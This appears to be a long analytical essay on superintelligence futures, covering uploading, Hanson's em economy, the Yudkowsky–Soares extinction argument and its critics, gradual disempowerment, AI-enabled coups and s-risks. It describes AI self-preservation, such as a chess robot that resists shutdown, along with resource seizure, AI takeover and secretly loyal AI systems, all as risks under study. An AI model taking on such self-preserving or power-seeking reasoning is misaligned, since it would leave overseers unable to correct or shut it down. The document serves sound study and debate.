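Moravec wanted uploading partly because he expected superintelligent machines. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines that had to describe their discoveries in baby talk. Kurzweil also wants people to keep up with the machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and that by 2045 people will connect their brains to the cloud and make themselves a million times more intelligent. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes his prediction that "the AIs will become part of us". More and more of a person's thinking could move to the computers this way, though she wouldn't be an upload because she would still need her brain.

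Superintelligence could also do the research. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) found a significant chance that people will achieve whole brain emulation before 2064, if it is feasible. Schons thinks his readers may live to see the first human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades, although researchers have so far built only simplified brain models, even for small animals. If human scientists would need 40 years on their own, and AI made them ten times faster, the work would take four years.

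Amodei is more cautious. He calls uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but thinks technological and societal challenges will probably delay it beyond the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that neuroscience will make up to a century of progress in those years. If Schons is right that uploading needs only a few decades of ordinary research, that much progress should be enough to achieve it. Amodei could reply that uploading needs more than a century of ordinary progress, or that laws and public opposition would delay it, but he doesn't say how much weight he gives to either.

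The predicted dates are closer together than they first seem. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, Amodei's window ends by 2038 at the latest, and Kurzweil's brain-copying robots would arrive a few years later. In 1989, Moravec set no date for uploading, but he expected machines with superb intellectual abilities by about 2030 and called mind transfer a real possibility for the foreseeable future.

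Superintelligence might also shorten Amodei's timetable. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei imagines AI systems only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for the whole 5 to 10 years. Much smarter systems might quickly build far more energy plants and far better computers, and so solve problems that are beyond today's computers. More computing power would help uploading less than it seems, because Schons argues that the main shortage is data about real neurons. A superintelligence would also have to invent better ways to measure them.

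### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Most advocates of uploading describe what it would do for one person. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asks what would happen if uploads, which he calls "ems", became cheap and anyone could copy them. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation and applies standard economics.

A company that trains one em as a lawyer can copy her a billion times, and each copy has the same skills and work habits. Hanson writes in io9 that each copy's wage would fall to the cost of the hardware that runs her, plus her share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to persuade two good ems to compete for the same kind of job.

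In a hypothetical example, a human lawyer earns $150,000 a year. Renting and powering the hardware for an em costs $6,000 a year, and training an em lawyer costs $200,000, or $2 per copy if the company makes 100,000 copies. At first the company can charge $140,000 a year for each copy and keep nearly all of it. But a rival with another em lawyer can charge $100,000 and still make a large profit, the first company can then cut its price to $50,000, and both can make as many copies as they can sell. The price stops falling near $6,002, because below that a new copy doesn't earn back its cost. Hanson allows for some extra pay and expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of hardware costs, which here means at most about $24,000. A human who needs $30,000 a year for food and rent couldn't live on that, and wages would fall further if hardware became cheaper.

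Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. A reviewer on Econlib, an economics website, calls this model a colossal failure for biological humans but accepts that it would apply to minds that people can copy like software. Hanson's claim that cheap copying would lead to low wages is therefore the strongest part of his argument, as long as companies may make as many copies as they like.

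Hanson thinks the em economy would double every few weeks, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. If it doubled every four weeks, it would double 13 times in a year and grow 8,192-fold (2¹³). If the number of ems kept pace, a million of them would become about eight billion in that year.

Most ems would be copies of the thousand or so most productive humans and would work perhaps 12 hours a day. Many would exist for only one task, because a copy that ends after eight hours of work needs a third as much hardware time as an em who works for eight hours and then rests for 16. Minds grow inflexible with experience, so an em would have to retire after a few subjective centuries, perhaps to a cheap life of leisure at a slower speed. At a thousand times human speed, a 300-year career would last less than four calendar months.

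Humans couldn't earn a living by working. Those who owned shares, land or patents would get rich quickly as the economy grew. The rest would depend on charity, which might be an offer to be uploaded.

### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson thinks that most ems would be glad to exist. Their wages would barely cover their running costs, but they wouldn't go hungry or fall ill, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. He notes that living near subsistence was normal for almost all animals that ever lived and for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago (quoted in Econlib, 2016). He also points out that productive people tend to be happier, and competition would favour copies of productive people. He suggests that an em would regard the end of a short-lived copy as a part of herself that she chose not to remember, rather than as a death. If what matters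 is how many beings find their lives worth living, a world with billions of contented ems would be a very good one.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks that such reassurances backfire. In a 2016 Econlib critique, he also asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and never complain. Hanson often predicts that ems will do what humans usually do. If Caplan is right, most of those predictions fail, because the ems would be very unusual humans. His objection also weakens the evidence that the ems would be happy, because employers would select workers who never complained, whether or not they had reason to. It doesn't show that the ems would be unhappy, since a workaholic may love her work.

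Other critics object that an em's life would count for little once she stopped earning. An em who could no longer pay for her hardware might face erasure, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Even the slow retirement Hanson describes, though cheap, would need someone to pay for it.

Governments could try to prevent the fall in wages. Hanson thinks strict limits on copying could work, but only with worldwide coordination and heavy surveillance, because places that allowed free copying would outgrow the others. Bostrom suggests making parents provide for each new mind out of their own wealth, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of his book. If every new mind received a share of a common pool instead, the number of minds would tend to grow until resources ran short. An em with $1 million who had to give each copy $100,000 could afford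 at most ten. This rule would need enforcement too, since an employer could gain by making copies in secret.

Hanson's picture also depends on ems arriving before human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, which implied two to four centuries in all. That estimate now looks far too slow. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, while nobody has emulated even a mouse. If superintelligence comes first and then makes uploading possible, employers will have little reason to hire ems. An AI lawyer that needed $600 of hardware a year would push the price of legal work far below the $6,000 that the em in the example needs to keep running. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same argument about human workers, though it adds that enough new capital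 or better technology could keep wages up. Uploads who couldn't earn their running costs would have to live on property or gifts, and whoever controlled the AI systems could take both away.

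## The case for human extinction through indifference

Uploads and humans could both lose everything they live on if nobody controlled the AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect this to happen. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that every human will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They expect the machine to use up what people need to live out of indifference rather than hatred, much as farmers drain a marsh where frogs live.

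### The argument as premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Training does not let developers choose an AI system's aims precisely.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not be kind merely because it was clever (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence).
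4. A superintelligence could defeat human resistance.
5. Human bodies and the human habitat use matter and energy that a superintelligence could put to other ends.
6. Therefore, humans would die as a side effect of whatever the superintelligence was doing.

Developers don't write an AI system's goals into its code. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that people train to paint a barn red. It might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn in training, but a far more capable system could satisfy all of them without a barn. They also compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had many surviving children, partly by making sex enjoyable. People then invented contraception,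 which let them enjoy sex without having children.

One reviewer of the book thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training fails. Evolution couldn't plan ahead, whereas developers can test a system in many situations and heavily penalise any attempt to harm people. Evolution also rewarded people only for reproducing, never for caring about reproduction. The reviewer gives a 70% chance that ordinary training would avoid catastrophic misalignment. If it did, the argument's first premise would be false, because a superintelligence that shared its developers' aims would have no reason to take what people need. But nobody has yet trained a superintelligence, so neither the argument nor the reviewer's estimate has been tested directly.

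### Why intelligence would not bring kindness

A machine clever enough to take over the world could understand that killing everyone is wrong and still do it. The best-known example comes from Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which a well-meaning team of programmers mistakenly gives a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. The machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It may understand human morality perfectly well, but that understanding doesn't help it make paperclips. Bostrom still recommended building a superintelligence, with great care and as soon as possible, because he thought it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

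Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the orthogonality thesis. It defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill helps a system reach a goal but doesn't give it one, just as a navigation app can find the fastest route to a hospital or a casino.

Someone who believes that some goals are irrational can still accept the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance at getting all his dental work done on Tuesdays. A superintelligence could likewise be excellent at planning and lack whatever makes people respond to moral reasons. Bostrom allows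 a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Even some sceptics accept this part of the argument. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The orthogonality thesis, though, is only a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't show that a bad goal is likely. Bostrom points out that if designers are competent enough to give a superintelligence the goal they choose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. He adds that an upload might inherit the motives of the person it was copied from. So the thesis removes one reason to expect a good goal, but the probability of a bad one still depends on how well developers can control what training produces.

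### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The argument doesn't depend on the paperclip goal, which nobody expects an AI to have, because many goals would give a system reasons to behave in similar ways. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) described several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, applies the idea to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A sufficiently capable robot would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it's off. It would also seek more energy and matter, and nothing in its goal would count against taking them from people.

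Suppose the robot wins 1,000 games a year and its goal is to win as many as possible. Its owner plans to scrap it tonight. If resisting has a 10% chance of keeping it running for another 50 years, resisting is worth 5,000 expected wins (0.1 × 50 × 1,000), while not resisting is worth none. The designers could penalise resistance by 10,000 wins, but then they would have to train the robot to recognise every form of resistance, which brings back the problem of choosing its aims precisely.

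Bostrom lists five such shared means: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A paperclip maker would have reason to keep its goal because it would make fewer paperclips if people changed the goal to making stamps. The same reasoning can be reassuring, since Bostrom also predicts in his 2003 paper that a friendly superintelligence would choose to stay friendly. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, which hardly anyone has to file a tax return, even though most people have good reasons to file one.

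In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these shared means to fuel, which almost all drivers have to stop for, wherever they are going. They imagine that a superintelligence would care about a hundred, ten thousand or ten million strange things, and that some of these preferences would be open-ended, so that more resources would always help. A large number of preferences makes this likely. If each of 10,000 preferences independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being open-ended, at least one almost certainly would be. But by the same calculation, if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the survival of humans, at least one almost certainly would.

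### How industrial growth alone could kill everyone

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", a line people still quote. The atoms in human bodies would be a weak motive by themselves, because eight billion people weigh about half a billion tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. But people also need farmland, sunlight and a narrow range of temperatures, and large-scale industry could deprive them of all three.

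A rough calculation shows how waste heat alone could cause human extinction. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Human industry uses about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but nuclear fission and fusion add new heat, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra away. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the new average surface temperature is roughly 288 K × (1 + *f*)^¼, where 288 K (15 °C) is today's average and *f* is the waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight.

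| Waste heat | Average surface temperature | Time to get there at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (today) | 15 °C | – | – |
| 12,000 terawatts (*f* = 0.1) | 22 °C | about 320 years | 9 years |
| 60,000 terawatts (*f* = 0.5) | 46 °C | about 400 years | 12 years |
| 120,000 terawatts (*f* = 1) | 69 °C | about 440 years | 13 years |

At an average of 46 °C, most of the world would be too hot for people or crops. If energy use doubled every four weeks, as Hanson expects output to do in an economy of uploads, the Earth would reach that temperature in less than a year. The formula leaves out changes in clouds and in the greenhouse effect. The real temperature would probably be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. But computers run more efficiently in cool surroundings, so a superintelligence might move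 its industry into space long before the Earth became that hot.

Industry in space could instead cool the Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects a superintelligence to surround the Sun with energy collectors or take it apart for fuel, either of which would freeze the Earth. By the same formula, losing half of its sunlight would cool the Earth to an average of about −31 °C. Soares adds that plants and animals contain about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day of sunlight provides, though he gives that figure from memory. If he is right, burning all life on Earth would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so there would be little reason to do it unless the system's goal was to collect all available energy.

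The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humans. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, which supports his point as far as sunlight is concerned. He also considers pollution from rapid industrialisation a more plausible cause of death than the loss of the Sun.

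Soares replied that his post was about an AI that is utterly indifferent to people. Such an AI wouldn't give up even a billionth of its resources for them, because it would get nothing in return. That answers Christiano's objection only if the indifference is complete. An AI with even a faint preference for keeping people alive would do so, because it would take so few resources, unless some other motive outweighed that preference. Soares suggests the AI would have one such motive to get rid of people, because they could build a second superintelligence that might become a rival. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could prevent that with few resources and without killing anyone.

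### Horses and the hope of trade

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* that humans could not rely on being useful to survive a superintelligence. After cars arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The horses that remained were either still useful for some jobs or had owners who loved them. An 80% fall in the human population would reduce eight billion people to 1.6 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares expect worse, because cars couldn't replace everything people liked about horses, whereas they think a superintelligence would find a better use for everything humans consume. Humans would then survive only if it cared about them.

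Economists have a reason to be more hopeful. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 tonnes of steel or 1,000 tonnes of glass a day, while a village can make one tonne of steel or two tonnes of glass. To make a tonne of glass, the AI gives up a tonne of steel, but the village only half a tonne. If the village sells the AI a tonne of glass for 0.75 tonnes of steel, each side ends up a quarter of a tonne of steel better off than if it had made both goods itself.

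The calculation depends on the village keeping its land and electricity. If the AI's own machines could use them to make ten tonnes of steel a day, the AI would gain that much by taking them and at most half a tonne a day by trading. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than theft. Soares makes the same point about cows. People keep them because nobody yet knows how to turn the same ingredients into something more useful, and he expects their numbers to drop sharply if laboratory-grown meat succeeds.

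Theft also takes effort and resources. European colonists traded with Native Americans for furs and deerskins for generations, even while taking most of their land. Unlike horses, people can bargain, own property and fight back. Whether this would help them depends on how easily a superintelligence could defeat human resistance. If it could do so with little effort, humans would have nothing to bargain with, but if fighting them took a lot of resources, it might do better to buy their glass.

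Some people would not mind if AI replaced humanity. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took over. They answer that they would welcome a future with many kinds of minds, but that a superintelligence with goals it acquired by accident probably wouldn't create one. Soares imagines an AI without feelings that burns every human for fuel and then fills whole galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is left to watch.

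### Whether random goals favour taking resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and grants that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible set of desires assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes more. Gallow asks whether Sia, given *n* options, has a greater than 1/*n* chance of choosing one that keeps her alive or brings her resources.

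Suppose one button leads to a world in which Sia survives and another to a world in which she doesn't. He finds that the chance she picks survival is one half, because every set of desires that favours the first world has a mirror image that favours the second. He does find three weaker tendencies, towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her desires and options that give her more choices later.

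A simple case explains the preference for later choices. Sia can open a door that leads to one outcome or a door that leads to a choice of three. If her desires rank the four outcomes at random, her favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. Money and energy usually bring more choices, which seems to give her a reason to seek them, but seizing them is risky, and Sia leans towards leaving less to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision.

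Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference that because resources would be useful to have, intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time. An AI whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it built a research laboratory first. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates the claim that resources are useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, a lottery ticket slightly raises the chance of paying off a mortgage, but few people would call buying one a step towards paying it off.

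Defenders of instrumental convergence have replied that most random desires are easier to satisfy with more control over the future, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow asks them to specify how they assign probabilities to possible desires, because the result depends on it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. For example, neither a loyal army nor a large fortune clearly gives a politician more power than the other.

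If Gallow is right, total ignorance about a superintelligence's goals doesn't justify concluding that it will probably take everything. But developers don't pick goals at random. They reward AI systems for finishing long and difficult tasks, and money, computing power and staying switched on help with many of those. So one can still make the narrower argument that training produces open-ended goals. Supporting it would take evidence about what training does, and Gallow calls for more empirical work in place of speculation.

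Another objection concerns only the claim that an AI would protect its goals. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Someone who stops wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational for skipping piano practice. Gallow's calculations support Bostrom on this point, so the question remains open. If the objection succeeds, a superintelligence might let people correct its goals, but it could still take a lot of resources before they did.

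Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AIs might want power but question whether the AIs would want it enough to destroy humanity. They point out that states seek power without obliterating every rival, partly because states may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. This argument challenges the step from takeover to extinction, but not the case for an AI takeover itself.

### How likely all the premises are together

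Even someone who finds each premise plausible may doubt that all of them are true. The reviewer who defended ordinary training gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to align them and a 30% chance that better methods fail as well. The reviewer also gives a 40% chance that no alarming incident leads people to shut AI down in time and an 80% chance that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying the five estimates gives about 2.6%, which the reviewer still calls an outrageous risk.

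The last two numbers concern the premise that a superintelligence could defeat human resistance. The reviewer argues that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world by thinking, and that new technology requires experiments that other people might notice. The reviewer also thinks a weaker AI would probably try something dangerous and fail before a stronger one succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, governments might restrict public access to AI while AI companies continued developing it.

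If AI improved slowly, people would have more time to learn from such incidents. Thorstad has argued elsewhere against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen, partly because good ideas get harder to find. If he is right, developers would have more time to correct an AI's aims, and governments would have more time to react. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on fast progress, because a superintelligence that took 50 years to arrive could still have aims that nobody chose.

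Critics of multiplying probabilities think the method makes the risk look too small. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six premises and estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Commenters accused him of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which an author lists many steps, gives each a moderate probability and overlooks other routes to the same result. Carlsmith replied that refusing to list the steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

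The method also goes wrong if the steps are related and the numbers don't reflect it. If ordinary training failed to align a superintelligence, the most likely reason would be that aims are hard to control, which would make better methods more likely to fail too. The reviewer says each number already assumes the earlier steps went badly, so the dispute is over whether the numbers were raised enough to reflect that. If the chance that better methods fail were 70% instead of 30%, and the chance that nobody shuts AI down in time were 70% instead of 40%, the result would be almost 11%, about four times as high. Carlsmith treated his own figures as uncertain for this sort of reason, and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%.

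## The case that humans survive without control, or that change is slow

The argument for extinction fails if any one of its premises is false, and humans might then live alongside superintelligence for a long time. They might have no say in what it does, as in Tegmark's zookeeper and benevolent-dictator scenarios. AI might also change daily life slowly enough that people have decades to adapt.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

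Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a more important reason is that they can't function without human labour and thought. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have it because they can do useful work.

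AI could break this link without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge of hiring, buying and investing may lose customers to a rival whose AI decides faster and costs less. A person takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Students stop preparing for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer skilled people and gives firms another reason to automate. Wages may rise for a while, because people still do the tasks AI can't. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages then collapse before AI can do every task.

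People could grow richer while they lost influence. Suppose they spend $70 trillion a year in a $100 trillion economy. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and people live on shares and government payments and spend $100 trillion a year. They have 43% more to spend, but their share of all spending has fallen from 70% to 10%, so most companies now produce things for AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if people could no longer afford what they need. If land prices also rose tenfold, for example, a family whose income had risen by 43% could afford only a seventh as much land as before.

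Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in public education, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to educate anyone. Obedient machines wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers can, and AI surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it began.

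Some governments already get most of their income from a source such as oil exports rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that depends on AI profits to behave similarly. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes its citizens and needs them as workers. The comparison with oil may understate the danger, because even the least democratic oil states need human soldiers, and a government with enough AI wouldn't.

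Culture has had a safeguard too, because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote most stories and kept most people company, a harmful idea could spread without needing healthy people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, developers trained later models on the posts, and some models from other companies now take on the character after a few lines of prompting.

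Governments might protect people from the economic losses, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a basic income. People would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. This could happen without a moment of takeover, even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none wanted power. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could still eventually die out, because people without influence might lose the resources that keep them alive. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process.

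### Whether people would let it happen

The main objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that all the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* make matters worse, whereas real societies also have loops that counteract harm. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who expected AI to make them powerless could likewise strike, elect governments that restrict AI, or riot, years before they lost their jobs. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity.

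Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Resistance would work best early, while employers and armies still need people, because a strike by workers whom AI has already replaced costs their former employer nothing. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that people would slide into powerlessness without a struggle, but they could lose, and he expects that the struggle might cause serious disruption.

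### A few people in control of aligned AI

Kulveit and his colleagues fear a future in which perhaps no human is in charge. Alternatively, a small group could keep control of AI and use it to rule everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), examines how this might happen. In their summary, they name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters, and warn that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

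Today, even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or reveal a plot. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With five people, it is about 95%. Five people could be enough if AI did the work of the other 995.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI makes a coup more likely. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could have sole access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

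A superintelligence that obeyed such a group might cure every disease without most people getting the cures. Suppose a treatment for ageing costs $100 per person. A ruler whose economy ran on AI wouldn't need healthy workers, and could offer the treatment only to people who obeyed. But treating all eight billion people would cost $800 billion, less than 1% of what the world now produces in a year, so a ruler would need only a little goodwill to pay for it. Either way, people would have no enforceable right to the treatment.

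Several companies and governments have advanced AI, and their rivalry is a real obstacle to any one of them seizing power as long as their systems are about equally good. If AI made research ten times faster, though, a company's six-month lead over its rivals would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* thinks that human attempts to seize power with AI would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use other people to keep them in check. The commenter grants that if AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who asked for it, that would be evidence that alignment works.

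### Comfortable futures that fall far short

Humans could also stay in control, share the wealth fairly and still achieve little of what was possible. "Better Futures", a 2025 essay series from Forethought by the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors, argues that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, and that even a common-sense utopia would miss almost all of its potential. A slave owner in 1750 could have imagined a world without hunger or disease in which slavery continued, and seen nothing wrong with it. People today could be making a mistake just as large, for instance about animals or digital minds.

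MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the claim with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. The factors could include how well people treat digital minds and use the resources of space. A civilisation that scored 0.7 on each of ten factors would achieve 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the best possible value, even if nobody in it were poor or unhappy.

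*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* compares humanity's search for a near-best future to a ship's crew looking for an island. The crew could arrive because the island is large (the "easy eutopia" view) or because they steer well towards a small one. If the island is small, survival alone won't get them there. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026), the series argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring its survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best possible value, for an expected 8%. Removing all risk of extinction would raise that to 10%, while doubling what survivors achieve would raise it to 16%.

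The 3% figure depends on multiplying the factors. If we average them instead, the same civilisation scores 70%, and a mostly great future is easy to reach. Multiplication makes sense for a failing that spoils everything else, as mass slavery would, but less sense for a shortage of good music. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. Someone who holds it would also see little loss in a comfortable future that created fewer happy beings than it could have. And if humanity will probably fail to reach a mostly great future anyway, it might do more good by improving life as it is.

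### Outcomes worse than extinction

A future with enough suffering could be worse than no future at all, but multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can't represent this because the result is never negative. Researchers call the danger of suffering on an enormous scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, works mainly on preventing s-risks.

They take the danger seriously partly because technology could multiply the number of beings that suffer. If software can feel pain, a million minds running at a thousand times human speed would go through a billion years of it in one calendar year. People could cause suffering without being cruel, for example by settling other planets and filling them with wild animals that mostly starve or get eaten. A superintelligence might predict what people will do by simulating them in such detail that the simulations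 suffer, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Suffering could also be deliberate, since an AI system in a conflict might threaten to torture minds its opponent cares about. An almost successful attempt at alignment could also produce an AI that kept people alive but misunderstood what makes a life bearable.

The usual objection is that futures full of suffering (s-risks) are very unlikely, because most goals don't require anyone to suffer and nobody knows whether software can feel anything. Those who worry about s-risks reply that a small chance matters if the outcome is bad enough. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a comfortable future +5 and a future full of suffering −100. A 5% chance of the suffering future then outweighs a 95% chance of the comfortable one (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25). But this result depends on the numbers chosen. If the chance of the suffering future is 0.1%, the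 average is almost +4.9, and no evidence so far shows which percentage is closer to the truth.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think the hopes and fears about superintelligence both come from treating AI as a separate species. They set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of the technology.

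Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a new AI method from the development of products that use it, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. Suppose a laboratory spends a year inventing an AI that can direct aircraft. A company then needs two years to turn it into a reliable product, controllers need three to learn when to trust it, and airports, unions and lawmakers need ten to change their rules. The total is 16 years, and it would still be about 15 if the laboratory worked ten times faster. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that real air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

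They also warn against confusing access to AI with its use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of them chose those models on any given day. Jobs can also survive where AI is heavily used. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton said people should stop training them.

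Programming has changed much faster, at least at Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code. But Anthropic makes the AI, and its programmers can test code in minutes and adopt new tools without a regulator's permission. Few other workplaces have all these advantages, so the example shows that AI can spread quickly in favourable conditions, but is weaker evidence of how quickly it will spread in courts or on building sites.

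### The dispute over superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that people owe their abilities more to their tools than to their biology, and that AI is one of those tools. A fair comparison is therefore between AI alone and people who use AI. They predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

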